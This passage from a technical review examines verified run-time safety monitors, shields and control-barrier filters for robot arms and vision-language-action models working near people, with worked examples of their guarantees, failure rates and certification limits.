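Rashid proved that the monitor never selects an action its policy forbids for the current risk level, and that it lets the robot continue unrestricted only when the level is "safe". Rashid also proved that the monitor always selects the mildest permitted action and gives the same result for the same inputs. These theorems cover every combination of limits and measurements, whereas tests can only sample them. The monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs cover, which avoids the mistakes a programmer could introduce by translating a verified design into separate code. The monitor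 also responded as intended in all seven scenarios Rashid ran, which ranged from an empty workspace to an emergency.

The logic is simple enough that a careful reviewer could probably find most errors by hand. The proof is still useful evidence, because it rules out a class of software mistakes that reviews and tests could miss.

But the theorems hold even when the limits are unsafe. Suppose an engineer sets the warning distance to 1.0 m and the stop distance to 0.5 m, and a worker is walking towards an arm that is approaching at 1.0 m/s. At 0.6 m, the monitor reports a warning and reduces the speed, as the theorems require. The separation formula gave a minimum distance of 1.48 m for that arm, so even an immediate stop would come too late. Rashid leaves the choice of limits to whoever applies the monitor to a system.

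The proof also starts from measurements already in the computer and doesn't cover how the sensors obtain them, so a distance reading that has been frozen for a second gets the same treatment as a fresh one. The monitor judges each state without reference to the previous one, and no theorem bounds how long the robot takes to carry out the selected action. The proof therefore doesn't show that the backup starts while it can still reach safety, a condition Simplex depends on.

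Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot or a live sensor stream, and lists deployment on robots and monitoring over time as future work. To use it in the packing cell, an integrator would have to measure the longest delay between a hand entering the sensor's field and the arm standing still, and derive the stop distance from that.

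## Verified stops and predictions of human movement

Unlike Rashid's monitor, SARA shield checks before every small step of the robot's motion that the arm can still stop in time. This run-time assurance program from the Technical University of Munich plans a complete stop to follow each step and lets the arm move only if nobody could reach it before it stops.

### One cycle of the shield

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, developed the shield for arms whose policies learn by trial and error. The policy might choose a new goal for the joints five times a second, while the shield runs 250 times a second. Each cycle has four steps:

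1. The shield plans an intended trajectory from the arm's present state to the policy's goal and takes one time step of it.
2. It appends a failsafe trajectory, a motion computed in advance that brings the arm to a safe stop. The arm brakes along the path it was already following.
3. It computes the reachable occupancy of each robot link and each human body part, which is all the space that each could occupy until the arm stands still.
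4. If no human volume meets a robot volume, the arm carries out the intended step. Otherwise it continues on the last failsafe trajectory that passed the check.

The volumes are capsules, cylinders with a half-sphere at each end, because a computer can quickly check whether two capsules overlap. The human capsules start at the measured position of each body part and grow in every direction at the highest human speed the designer assumes.

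Suppose an arm is moving towards a worker's hand at 1.0 m/s, can brake at 2.5 m/s² and has a shield that runs every 4 milliseconds. The arm needs 0.404 seconds to take one more step and then stop, and it travels about 20 cm in that time. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s could cover 65 cm in the same time. The shield therefore allows the step if the hand is more than 85 cm away, plus allowances for the thickness of the arm and hand and for measurement errors and delays. If the arm is moving away from the hand at the same speed, 44 cm is enough, because the shield compares the volumes for each time interval separately and the arm has moved on by the time the hand could arrive.

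This suits a VLA because the shield only has to cover the next step and the stop after it, both of which it plans itself, whereas a scanner's field has to surround all the space the arm might enter.

### Why the arm always has a way to stop

The arm's indefinite safety is proved by induction. The arm starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. If it has a verified stop available at the start of one cycle, it will also have one at the start of the next. If the new plan passes the check, the arm takes one step and then has the new plan's stop available. If the new plan fails, the arm follows the old stop, which the shield has already verified all the way to standstill. The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so it would hold even if the policy output random numbers.

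The argument depends on assumptions about the sensors, the people and the arm. The sensors must locate every body part, with known limits on their error and delay. Nobody may move faster than the assumed speed, which was 2.0 m/s in the 2022 version and 1.6 m/s in a later one. A hand moving at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m during the stop in the example, almost twice the distance the shield allows for. The arm must follow its planned path within a known error, even when it carries a heavy box, and it must be safe when it is standing still.

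An integrator can test most of these premises without the VLA. The first is the hardest to satisfy in a factory, because the researchers tracked people with a motion-capture system in a laboratory.

The check also slows the robot's work. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes a simulation based on recordings of six people doing five tasks at a robot's table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws. With the shield set to prevent all contact, the arm covered 59.2% of the path it would have covered without any safeguard. With a fixed rule that stopped the arm whenever someone came within 1.17 m of its base, it covered 6.8%.

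### Allowing gentle contact

A shield that prevents all contact also prevents handovers. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated collaboration tasks, included an earlier contact mode that slowed the arm to 5 mm/s before it could touch anyone. The newer variant limits the arm's kinetic energy instead. A plan passes if contact is impossible or if the energy at any possible contact is below the limit for the body part involved. For a blunt surface, the limit is 0.49 joules (J) for a hand, 1.6 J for the chest and 0.11 J for the face. If a sharp edge could trap any of these body parts, the limit drops to 0.02 J. A moving mass of 4.3 kg has 0.49 J of kinetic energy at 0.48 m/s and 0.02 J at 0.10 m/s.

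The shield uses the same volumes to check whether the arm could trap someone. It can rule this out if the person can't reach the table, if the gap between arm and table stays wider than the body part, or if every point on the arm is moving away from the table. Distinguishing trapping from free contact raised the arm's progress in the simulation from 82.3% to 92.6%. In 100 force measurements of trapping contacts on a real arm, the initial impact never exceeded its limit. The energy check doesn't cover the sustained force after the impact, so the researchers added a separate reaction that reduced this force within a tenth of a second. They assume that people don't push themselves into a harmful contact.

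The energy limits are also useful without the shield, but only for the body parts an engineer considers. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports energies of 0.295 J and 0.167 J for the two arms of a deployed robot when people are close enough to make it slow down. These energies are below the limits for the hands, arms and torso, the regions in the analysis, but above the 0.11 J limit for the face, so the result relies on nobody leaning their head into the path of the robot's arms.

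### Replacing the worst case with a forecast

The human capsules grow at full speed in every direction, even when the worker is calmly reaching for a box on the left. Thumm and colleagues replaced them with a learned forecast so that the robot arm could come closer. This makes the forecast part of the safety function. If the forecast places the worker's hand in the wrong volume, the shield may approve a step that hits the hand.

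Two cameras supply 25 pairs of images a second. A neural network estimates the position of 13 joints in each image, together with a covariance matrix that describes how uncertain each position is in each direction. Triangulation combines the two views into a 3D pose and carries the uncertainties over to it. A second network takes the last 50 poses (two seconds of movement) and predicts the next 10 (0.4 seconds), again with a covariance matrix for each joint.

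A network's estimate of its own uncertainty can be wrong. Thumm and colleagues correct it with conformal prediction, a method that turns any predictor's output into a set containing the truth with a chosen probability, provided new data resemble the calibration data. For each calibration example, they compare the actual error with the uncertainty the network predicted. The nonconformity score is

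$$A = \frac{\lVert p - \hat p \rVert}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C)}},$$

where $p$ is the joint's true position, $\hat p$ is the predicted position and $\lambda_{\max}(C)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. The denominator is the predicted standard deviation in the most uncertain direction. A 6 cm error with a predicted standard deviation of 5 cm gives a score of 1.2.

With $n$ calibration examples and an accepted miss rate of $\epsilon$, the threshold $\alpha$ is the score at position

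$$\lceil (1-\epsilon)(n+1) \rceil$$

when the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. The prediction set is a sphere around $\hat p$ with radius $\alpha\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C)}$.

Suppose an engineer wants 80% coverage and has nine scores for a wrist: 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.1. The threshold is the eighth-lowest score (0.8 × 10 = 8), which is 2.0. A clearly visible wrist with a predicted standard deviation of 3 cm gets a sphere with a 6 cm radius, and a half-hidden one with a standard deviation of 10 cm gets a 20 cm radius. If the next score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the new ranking, it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight and therefore no larger than 2.0. This holds however inaccurate the network is, because poor predictions only make the spheres larger.

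Thumm and colleagues chose 99.99%, which takes at least 9,999 calibration examples. Binny and Dixit (2025) explain in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that with fewer examples, the position lies beyond the end of the list and the radius is infinite. The percentage is an average over possible calibration sets. By their formula for a single fixed set, 9,999 independent examples would leave a one-in-twenty chance that the true miss rate is above 0.03%, when the intended rate is 0.01%.

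The shield joins the spheres of neighbouring joints into capsules and adds the thickness of the body part. Between and beyond the predicted times, the radius grows at 2.0 m/s. Processing took a median of 66 milliseconds. With that delay, an arm that needs 0.404 seconds to stop would still be moving 70 milliseconds after the forecast ends, which adds 14 cm to the radius.

### Smaller spheres and their price

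Thumm and colleagues tested the forecast on Human3.6M, a public dataset of recorded human movement. They compared it with a worst-case model that starts from the same camera-based pose and assumes the person can move at 2.0 m/s in any direction.

| Model of human movement | Median volume | 95th percentile of volume | Upper bound on PFH_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.686 m³ | 3.244 m³ | $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
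| Conformal, one threshold per joint and time | 0.090 m³ | 0.651 m³ | $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Conformal, one threshold for the whole prediction | 0.413 m³ | 6.352 m³ | $1.9 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| The network's own uncertainty, uncalibrated | 0.011 m³ | 0.174 m³ | $1.6 \times 10^{-2}$ |

The median volume is 0.090 m³ for the main method and 0.686 m³ for the worst-case model, which is 7.6 times as large. Spheres of those volumes would have radii of 28 cm and 55 cm, so the reduction in distance is proportionally smaller, though 27 cm is still a lot at a packing bench.

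Without calibration, the bound corresponds to a dangerous failure about every 62 hours. For a certifier, the single threshold deserves more attention than the main result. Because it uses the worst score in each whole prediction, its bound is 50 times lower than the main method's. Its median volume is still 40% smaller than the worst-case model's, but its largest spheres become very large, so the arm would sometimes stop unnecessarily.

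### How a few hundred misses become an hourly figure

At a confidence of 99.999%, counting failure-free hours would have taken 11.5 million hours. Thumm and colleagues instead split a dangerous failure into two events. In a prediction failure $F$, at least one joint lies outside its sphere. In a dangerous failure $D$, the robot touches the person although the shield approved the motion. If every joint is inside its sphere, the shield's check excludes contact, so $D$ can't happen without $F$. This gives

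$$\text{PFH}_D \le N_h \cdot P(F) \cdot P(D \mid F),$$

where $N_h$ is the number of checks in an hour, and the researchers use an upper confidence limit for each probability.

One check every 4 milliseconds makes 900,000 checks an hour. The researchers counted 436 failed predictions in the test recordings and set an upper limit of 1.3% on $P(F)$. That limit is much higher than the miss rate of a single sphere because each prediction contains 130 spheres.

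For $P(D \mid F)$, they placed the failed predictions at random positions and angles around a simulated robot that was repeating a recorded pick-and-place motion. In 265 billion placements, the shield approved four motions that led to contact. The upper limit is about $8.1 \times 10^{-11}$, so

$$900{,}000 \times 0.013 \times 8.1 \times 10^{-11} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}.$$

The simulation scatters people within 10 m of the robot, so most of the 265 billion placements are well away from the arm. The simulated people spend only 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace, while a worker at the packing bench is there all the time. If the danger is proportional to time spent near the arm, the bound for that worker becomes $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, which is only in the range for PL a.

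The 99.999% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. The simulation uses each of the 436 failed predictions in roughly 600 million placements, so it measures the effect of those failures very precisely but can't show what another person's failures would look like. A few misses of half a metre could matter more than hundreds of misses of a centimetre. The test also excluded all movements faster than 2.0 m/s, and when something goes wrong, a worker is most likely to move suddenly.

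### "Necessary but not sufficient"

Thumm and colleagues describe their bound as "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d. ISO 13849-1 also sets requirements for the control system's structure, how well it detects its own faults, faults that disable several parts at once, and software errors. Thumm and colleagues' pipeline is a single channel without redundant hardware, so it can't on its own meet Category 3, which requires the safety function to survive any single fault. They list guaranteed response times as future work.

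The bound also covers only prediction failures, so in a real cell the engineer has to add hardware failures. The safety controller and drives from the packing example contribute $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$, which brings the total to $1.16 \times 10^{-6}$. This is outside PL d even before counting the cameras and the computer. With the single threshold, the total is $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$, which leaves room for them within PL d.

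The researchers also ran the system on a real Franka arm, which in every test stopped before the operator could reach it. These tests show that the parts work together, but they add little statistical support for the hourly figure because they used one depth camera, while the figure is based on a two-camera setup.

### Whose movements the calibration covers

The ranking argument behind conformal prediction requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one would be equally likely in any order. Consecutive video frames aren't exchangeable, because a hand's position in one frame largely determines its position in the next. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that the assumption "may fail drastically" in a time series.

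At 25 images a second, a camera can record 9,999 overlapping examples in less than seven minutes. Neighbouring examples share 49 of their 50 input poses, so the recording contains far fewer than 9,999 independent movements. When Thumm and colleagues estimate $P(F)$, they account for this overlap by measuring how long failures tend to persist and reducing the effective number of test examples accordingly. But their quantile rule still counts every calibration example in full.

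A cleaner approach is to treat a whole recording as one example. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) divides its data by complete trajectories, but its guarantee covers only moments chosen in advance, not the time between them. *CRISP* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats whole motion sequences as exchangeable. It aimed for 90% coverage and achieved 89.9% on recordings of assembly-line work. In a separate test on two workers, adding the prediction regions to a collision warning raised the share of dangerous cases it caught from 47% to 68%, but also caused more false alarms. The warning still missed about a third of dangerous cases, so 90% coverage is far too low for a safety function. Reaching 99.99% coverage this way would take at least 9,999 separate sequences.

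#### A second person

Separate sequences from one person don't solve the problem either, because people move differently. Thumm and colleagues calibrated on half the recordings of one person and tested on one other person. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) studies the same problem with pupils from different classrooms. Its method gives every calibration group equal weight and reserves one further share for the new group, whose scores could be arbitrarily large. With $K$ people, the reserved share is $1/(K+1)$. To guarantee 99.99% coverage for a new worker, that share must be at most one in 10,000, which requires at least 9,999 people. With one person, the share is a half, so the method gives no finite radius for any coverage above 50%.

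This follows from assuming nothing about how much people differ. In practice the forecast transferred fairly well to the test person, with a miss rate per sphere of 0.016% against the intended 0.01%. An engineer could argue that workers are similar enough for a few dozen people to suffice, but would have to defend that assumption to the certifier. The engineer could also record each new worker for a while before relying on the forecast. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to cases where some observations from the new group are already available.

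The worker may also change behaviour in response to the robot. Someone who notices that the arm now comes within 30 cm may pull back or start working around it. The calibration data from Human3.6M contain neither reaction, only everyday actions such as eating, phoning and walking a dog. Binny and Dixit address this by collecting new data with the updated controller, recalibrating and repeating until the behaviour settles. They prove that this process converges if each change in the safety margin causes a sufficiently small change in behaviour, but they have only tested it in simulations with two or three moving agents.

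### New clothes and unfamiliar images

A new jacket can cause errors earlier in the pipeline, when the network locates joints in the image. In *Are Pose Estimators Ready for the Open World?* (2024), Kister, Sárándi and colleagues generated pairs of images that showed the same pose with different clothing. For three of the pose estimators they tested, the change increased the error at the worst joint by more than 5 cm in 14.6% to 29.1% of poses. *PoseExaminer* (2023) reports that clothing made little difference in simple poses but more in difficult ones. Neither study included the network that Thumm and colleagues used. A second camera may help, but *Multi-view Pose Fusion for Occlusion-Aware 3D Human Pose Estimation* (2024) reports that results in a real industrial cell were worse than those in the literature, because objects blocked every camera's view and the cameras weren't perfectly synchronised.

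A jacket unlike anything in the training images is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the data on which a model was trained or calibrated. Thumm and colleagues use a detector from *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024). Roughly, it gives an input a high score if the network's output depends on combinations of parameters that the training data did little to determine. One copy of the detector checks the images and another checks the sequence of poses.

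Discarding every suspicious image would be impractical because each forecast needs 50 valid poses in a row. If the detector rejected 5% of images at random, 92.3% of forecasts would fail. The researchers instead replace a rejected pose with the one the previous forecast predicted for that moment. They accept a new forecast only if the last three poses came from valid images and the sequence looks normal. Otherwise, they keep using the old forecast. In a replay of the dataset, this method reduced the share of time steps without enough valid poses from 16.6% to 12.6%, a 24% reduction, while the average prediction error rose by 1.9%. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to reused forecasts because the researchers did not calibrate the spheres on them.

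The detector's best test results came from easy cases. It distinguished the dataset's images from pictures of tigers almost perfectly, and it was nearly as good at spotting pose sequences in scrambled order. A worker in a new jacket is much harder to identify as unfamiliar. In the test behind the hourly figure, the detectors removed only two of the 436 prediction failures. The researchers had set the thresholds to reject about 10% of normal inputs, and rejecting 10% at random would have removed about 44 of the failures.

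In *SPARC*, Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026) had more success with a different uncertainty score for motion forecasts. The 10% of cases with the highest scores had 1.79 times the average error. They caution that the score isn't a universal out-of-distribution detector.

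## Safety filters fitted to vision-language-action models

The filters and shields described so far start from a known boundary or a measured human position. Researchers have recently attached similar filters to VLAs, mostly to stop a robot arm from knocking over objects on a table. VLAs are harder to filter because of what they output and how engineers train them.

### What a VLA leaves to the filter

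A VLA generates each action chunk from images that grow older as the arm carries the chunk out. *REACT* (2026) reduces this problem by spreading the denoising over several control cycles, so newer images can influence it. A filter that checks each action just before the arm carries it out can use newer measurements than the VLA used to generate the chunk. But the VLA gets no information about the filter's corrections until it starts the next chunk.

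Some robots average overlapping action chunks to reduce jitter, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). If one chunk would move the robot to the left of a bottle and the next would move it to the right, both may be safe even though their average hits the bottle. The filter therefore has to check the averaged command.

A control barrier function (CBF) also needs the position and shape of each obstacle, but a VLA turns images into motions without producing a list of objects. The filter therefore needs its own perception system to locate objects and identify which ones are obstacles. The gripper has to touch a part to pack it, so a filter that kept the gripper away from every object would make the task impossible.

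Many VLAs command the gripper's movement and leave the joints to a conventional controller. A filter that adjusts only the gripper's movement can keep the gripper clear of a bottle but still let the arm's elbow knock it over.

Training demonstrations usually show someone completing the task with no filter interfering. When a filter pushes the arm off its usual path, the VLA receives images unlike those it was trained on.

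### Filtering the finished command

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, a filter that works on a VLA's finished output. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton". A detector finds that object in the image, and depth measurements from two viewpoints turn it into a cloud of 3D points. The program discards outlying points and fits the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper. A control barrier function (CBF) then changes each command as little as necessary to keep the two ellipsoids apart. This step takes 0.356 milliseconds, a small fraction of the time the VLA needs.

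The researchers tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, their version of the LIBERO simulation with an added obstacle in each scene. The VLA was π0.5, the successor to π0. Across 1,600 episodes, adding AEGIS raised the share without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9% and the share in which the arm completed its task from 57.8% to 67.5%. Task completion can improve because an arm that knocks over a carton often blocks its own way to the target. The researchers also ran two tasks on a real Franka arm and show the results in a video, but report no counts.

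Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper won't hit the obstacle, provided that the perception system identifies the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. When a learned model identifies the obstacle, the proof shows only that the gripper will avoid the obstacle's ellipsoid. If the vision-language model names only the milk carton, a worker's hand beside it has no ellipsoid, and the filter won't keep the gripper away from it. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to obstacles that were misidentified or inaccurately located, and some to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover.

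#### Reading the target from the VLA

Using a large model to name an obstacle is slow, so filters of this kind typically do it once, at the start of an episode. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces this step with a signal from inside the VLA. An attention head is a component that weights different parts of the input, and in π0.5 a few heads put most of their weight on the object the arm is about to approach. The researchers chose one such head after examining four episodes.

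At every control step, a segmentation network outlines the movable objects and depth data give their positions. The program scores each object by adding up the head's attention on it over recent frames and dividing the total by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. If one object scores clearly higher than the rest, the filter treats it as the target and everything else as an obstacle. Otherwise it treats every object as an obstacle. If no safe command exists, the arm makes an emergency stop.

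Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, but the whole filter takes 49.3 milliseconds on average. The control cycle is 50 milliseconds, so some cycles probably exceed the limit.

The table shows results averaged over SafeLIBERO's four groups of tasks. The comparison filter gets the exact shape and position of one obstacle from the simulator at the start and never updates them.

| Obstacle | Filter | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed |
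|---|---|---|---|
| Still | None | 82.3% | 56.4% |
| Still | Fixed at the start | 20.8% | 70.4% |
| Still | Attention-guided | 27.4% | 69.3% |
| Moving | None | 76.3% | 69.4% |
| Moving | Fixed at the start | 70.8% | 63.5% |
| Moving | Attention-guided | 26.9% | 69.1% |

When the obstacle moves, a filter that relies on the starting position is almost useless. The attention-guided filter does much better but still allows a collision in more than a quarter of episodes. All these tests were in simulation, and the filter protects only the gripper. Park and colleagues call their barrier a practical margin, not a formal certificate, so it gives no strict guarantee even with perfect perception.

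Using the VLA's own attention also complicates certification. If the VLA misidentifies a worker's gloved hand as the part it should pick up, the same error could remove the hand from the list of obstacles. The filter would then stop protecting the hand just as the arm reached for it. An engineer could prevent this particular failure by never allowing a hand to count as a target, but that requires a reliable hand detector.

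#### Covering more of the arm

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends AEGIS with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. A vision-language model still identifies one hazard at the start. The program then tracks points on the hazard from image to image and moves the hazard's ellipsoid with them. Checking the five ellipsoids on a laptop processor takes at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of steps. A tracking update runs every fifth step and takes about 3 milliseconds.

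In simulations under six conditions, five of them with a moving hazard, the filter reduced collisions from 65.6% to 27.3% of episodes. Task success hardly changed, at 62.9% without the filter and 61.4% with it. The benchmark defines a collision broadly, as any episode in which the hazard shifts by more than a millimetre. The share of episodes in which the arm touched the hazard fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

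When the obstacles were stationary, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper lowered the collision rate from 31.3% to 25.2%. When the simulator supplied the exact geometry, the rate with all five ellipsoids was still 14.4%, so better perception would remove less than half of the remaining collisions. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoid, and the filter only approximates how the joints will move when the gripper follows a command.

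Agarwal and Raghunathan also tested the filter on a small physical arm, an SO-101. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it. A person carried the hazard by hand in these tests, but the filter was meant to protect the object.

The simulated hazards moved at 5 cm/s, so they travelled 1.25 cm in the quarter of a second between tracking updates. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s would travel 40 cm in that time. The filter also has no term for the hazard's speed, so it doesn't keep a larger distance from a fast-approaching hand.

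Agarwal and Raghunathan state that their guarantee holds only for a fixed hazard with exactly known geometry, and only when the optimisation has a solution. When there is no solution, the current program sends the VLA's unfiltered command to the arm and records the event. A safety function has to stop the arm instead when it can't find a safe command.

### Correcting the chunk during sampling

A filter that corrects one action at a time may not react until the arm is close to an obstacle, and then it has to make a large correction. With a flow-matching VLA, a filter can instead correct the whole chunk of actions during denoising, because each denoising step already contains a rough version of it.

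*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) uses this rough version to forecast the gripper's path. After each of the ten denoising steps in π0.5, it adds up the planned movements to predict where the gripper will be after each of the next ten actions. If the predicted path comes too close to an obstacle, an optimiser finds the smallest change to the chunk that satisfies a CBF condition along the whole path. This takes less than a millisecond. The VLA then continues denoising from the corrected chunk and can adapt the rest of the motion to the detour.

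English and colleagues report that 82.8% of episodes on SafeLIBERO were free of collisions and the arm completed 81.6% of tasks, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. The AEGIS figures match those Hu and colleagues reported when it controlled only the gripper's position and had to find the obstacle with learned perception. English and colleagues took exact obstacle positions from the simulator, so some of the improvement may come from better information rather than from correcting the whole chunk. Even with exact positions, 17.2% of episodes included a collision.

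*Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* describes a similar method for boundaries that an engineer sets in advance, such as a plane above the table or a sphere that the arm must stay out of. It combines the clearances $b_1, \dots, b_n$ at all steps of a chunk into one smooth barrier. The usual form of such a combination is

$$h = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\kappa b_i},$$

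where $\kappa$ sets how closely $h$ follows the smallest clearance. Since $h$ is never larger than the smallest $b_i$, keeping $h$ non-negative keeps every step on the safe side. The price is some lost space. If all 50 steps of a chunk have a clearance of 5 cm and $\kappa$ is 100 per metre, $h$ is only 1.1 cm.

The research team ran more than 150 trials on a real SO-101 arm:

| Method | Trials without a safety violation | Tasks completed |
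|---|---|---|
| π0 without a filter | 15.0% | 75.0% |
| CBF after the VLA | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Barrier during denoising | 100% | 77.4% |

A CBF with a known plane and an accurate model of the arm should keep far more than 68% of trials safe. The conventional filter's weak result may therefore be due more to how the team implemented it, or how precisely the arm followed commands, than to filtering finished commands in general. The new method's perfect record is also limited evidence for certification. Even if all 150 trials had used that method, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate would be 2%.

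This guarantee doesn't depend on learned perception, because the engineer specifies the boundary. However, it covers the action chunk as it leaves the sampler, so it holds for the arm's motion only if the arm follows the chunk accurately. The barrier also runs inside the VLA's software, where retraining the model or changing the sampler could affect it. An integrator who needs a certified boundary can set a position limit in the robot's safety controller and use the barrier to keep the VLA from repeatedly hitting that limit.

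Other versions change when the correction happens or what information it requires. *SafeFlowMatcher* (2025), a motion planner, predicts a path first and then corrects it. The method in *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) needs only a yes-or-no answer about whether a motion is feasible, which would help when nobody can write down a barrier function.

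### Shrinking the set of permitted actions

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) restricts the actions the policy can choose from. The method, originally called Any-Body Guard, works with joint angles, so it covers the whole arm and can also prevent the arm from hitting itself.

The program receives the joint angles, the proposed actions, and the position and size of every object nearby. It starts with a box of possible joint positions around the current one and draws 1,024 random samples from it. A simulator checks which samples would cause a collision. If too many would, the program cuts off part of the box with flat boundaries and tries again, up to 12 times. The result is a polytope (a region with flat sides) that is mostly free of collisions.

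The program then scales the proposed action to fit. Suppose a joint may normally turn by up to 10 degrees in one step, but the polytope ends at 6 degrees in that direction. A command of 10 degrees becomes 6, and a command of 5 becomes 3. A conventional filter would leave the 5-degree command unchanged and reduce every command above 6 degrees to exactly 6, so the arm would often end up at the edge of the safe region. Scaling avoids this, but slows some actions that were already safe.

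The guarantee is statistical. With the published settings, there should be at most a 0.5% chance that more than 2% of the polytope's volume is unsafe, and at most a 5% chance that this happens at least once in a chunk of ten actions. However, the proposition behind these figures requires at least 2,119 samples at these settings, more than the published 1,024, so a certifier would need to recheck the percentages.

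The guarantee limits the unsafe share of the polytope's volume, but a policy doesn't pick points at random. One that keeps heading for the same obstacle may repeatedly choose points in the unsafe 2%. If the polytope fails the statistical test, the fallback moves the arm towards the centre of the same polytope, which is plausible but has no guarantee.

Beaudin and colleagues tested the method with two kinds of robot and three policies, in simulation and on hardware. They report less than half the performance loss of the best existing safeguard, and fewer collisions than the guarantee allows. But the proof assumes that the objects' positions are known and that the objects stay still while the arm moves, so it doesn't cover a worker's moving hand. If a learned model supplies the positions, its errors add to the 2%.

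### When a correction leads somewhere unfamiliar

A filter can prevent a collision and still cause the task to fail. If the VLA is reaching for a part and the filter lifts the gripper 6 cm to clear a bottle, the gripper may close 6 cm above the part, because the remaining actions in the chunk are movements relative to the old path. The VLA then generates the next chunk from images taken at a height that is rare in its training data, and it may output erratic actions that require the filter to intervene again.

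Hu and colleagues observed this with AEGIS, a filter that reduced collisions on SafeLIBERO's longest tasks but also lowered the success rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the hazard but failed its task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. Some of these episodes would otherwise have ended in both a collision and a failed task, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar states alone.

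Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tried to solve the problem through training. Their method, InteR-VLA, uses demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths. In the "diverse" version, there is no obstacle in the way, and the demonstrator takes curved paths or passes to the left or right. In the "multimodal" version, an obstacle blocks the direct path and the demonstrator goes around or over it.

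The reasoning behind this is simple. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of states in ordinary demonstrations, $p_\nu$ the distribution in the varied ones and $p_{\mathbb S}$ the distribution the robot encounters with a filter. If a share $\beta$ of the training data is varied, the distance $D$ between training and use satisfies

$$D(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\mathbb S}) \le (1-\beta)\,D(p_0, p_{\mathbb S}) + \beta\,D(p_\nu, p_{\mathbb S}).$$

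Here $D$ adds up the differences between two distributions over all states. If the varied demonstrations are closer to what the filtered robot encounters, including them brings the training data closer too. But nobody can check this in advance, because $p_{\mathbb S}$ depends on the policy, the filter and the surroundings. A smaller distance also doesn't guarantee a higher success rate.

The experiments are therefore more persuasive than the theorem. They used a real Franka arm and two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. Each version used the same 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more, so the amount of data was equal. An obstacle always blocked the direct path. The filter was based on AEGIS. Each figure in the table comes from 20 attempts.

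| VLA and task | No filter | Filter, ordinary data | Filter, diverse data | Filter, multimodal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge into basket | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, close drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge into basket | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, close drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The figures are task success rates. Every attempt without a filter included a collision, and no attempt with one did. With ordinary data, π0.5 rarely completed the task when filtered, while GR00T N1.5 did better. Varied demonstrations restored most of the lost performance and often improved on the unfiltered result. They also helped when the obstacle's size, type or location changed.

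π0.5 still needed the filter after training. With the filter off, it avoided collisions in 80% of attempts at the sponge task after diverse training and 65% after multimodal training. With unfamiliar obstacles, the rates fell to 50% and 35%.

The 240 filtered attempts in the table put the collision rate below about 1.2% per attempt, at 95% confidence. This is much better than AEGIS's record on SafeLIBERO, probably in part because the tests used few kinds of obstacle and placed them in plain view. Nobody worked beside the arm during the tests. Training on many different paths could also make the arm's movements harder for a worker to predict, but the researchers didn't measure this.

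Another way to avoid unfamiliar states is to brake along the path the arm was already following, as SARA shield does. The arm can then wait and continue from a familiar position. Huang and colleagues point out that this doesn't help when something permanently blocks the path. In a packing cell, it seems sensible to brake for people, who usually move away, and to detour only around obstacles that stay put, such as cartons.

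### Safety function or fewer stops

None of the tests described here used a person as the obstacle, and the collision rates are far too high for a safety function. AEGIS had a collision in 31.1% of SafeLIBERO episodes, which lasted about 13 seconds on average, so about 87 episodes per hour had a collision. SafeLIBERO puts an obstacle in every scene, and a collision can mean moving a milk carton by a few millimetres, which isn't an injury. But even if an obstacle appeared in only one task in a thousand, the rate would be 87,000 times the upper limit for PL d.

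Even if the rates improved quickly, an integrator who relied on one of these filters to protect people would still need a failure rate for the model that locates the hand, and a proof about the CBF doesn't provide one.

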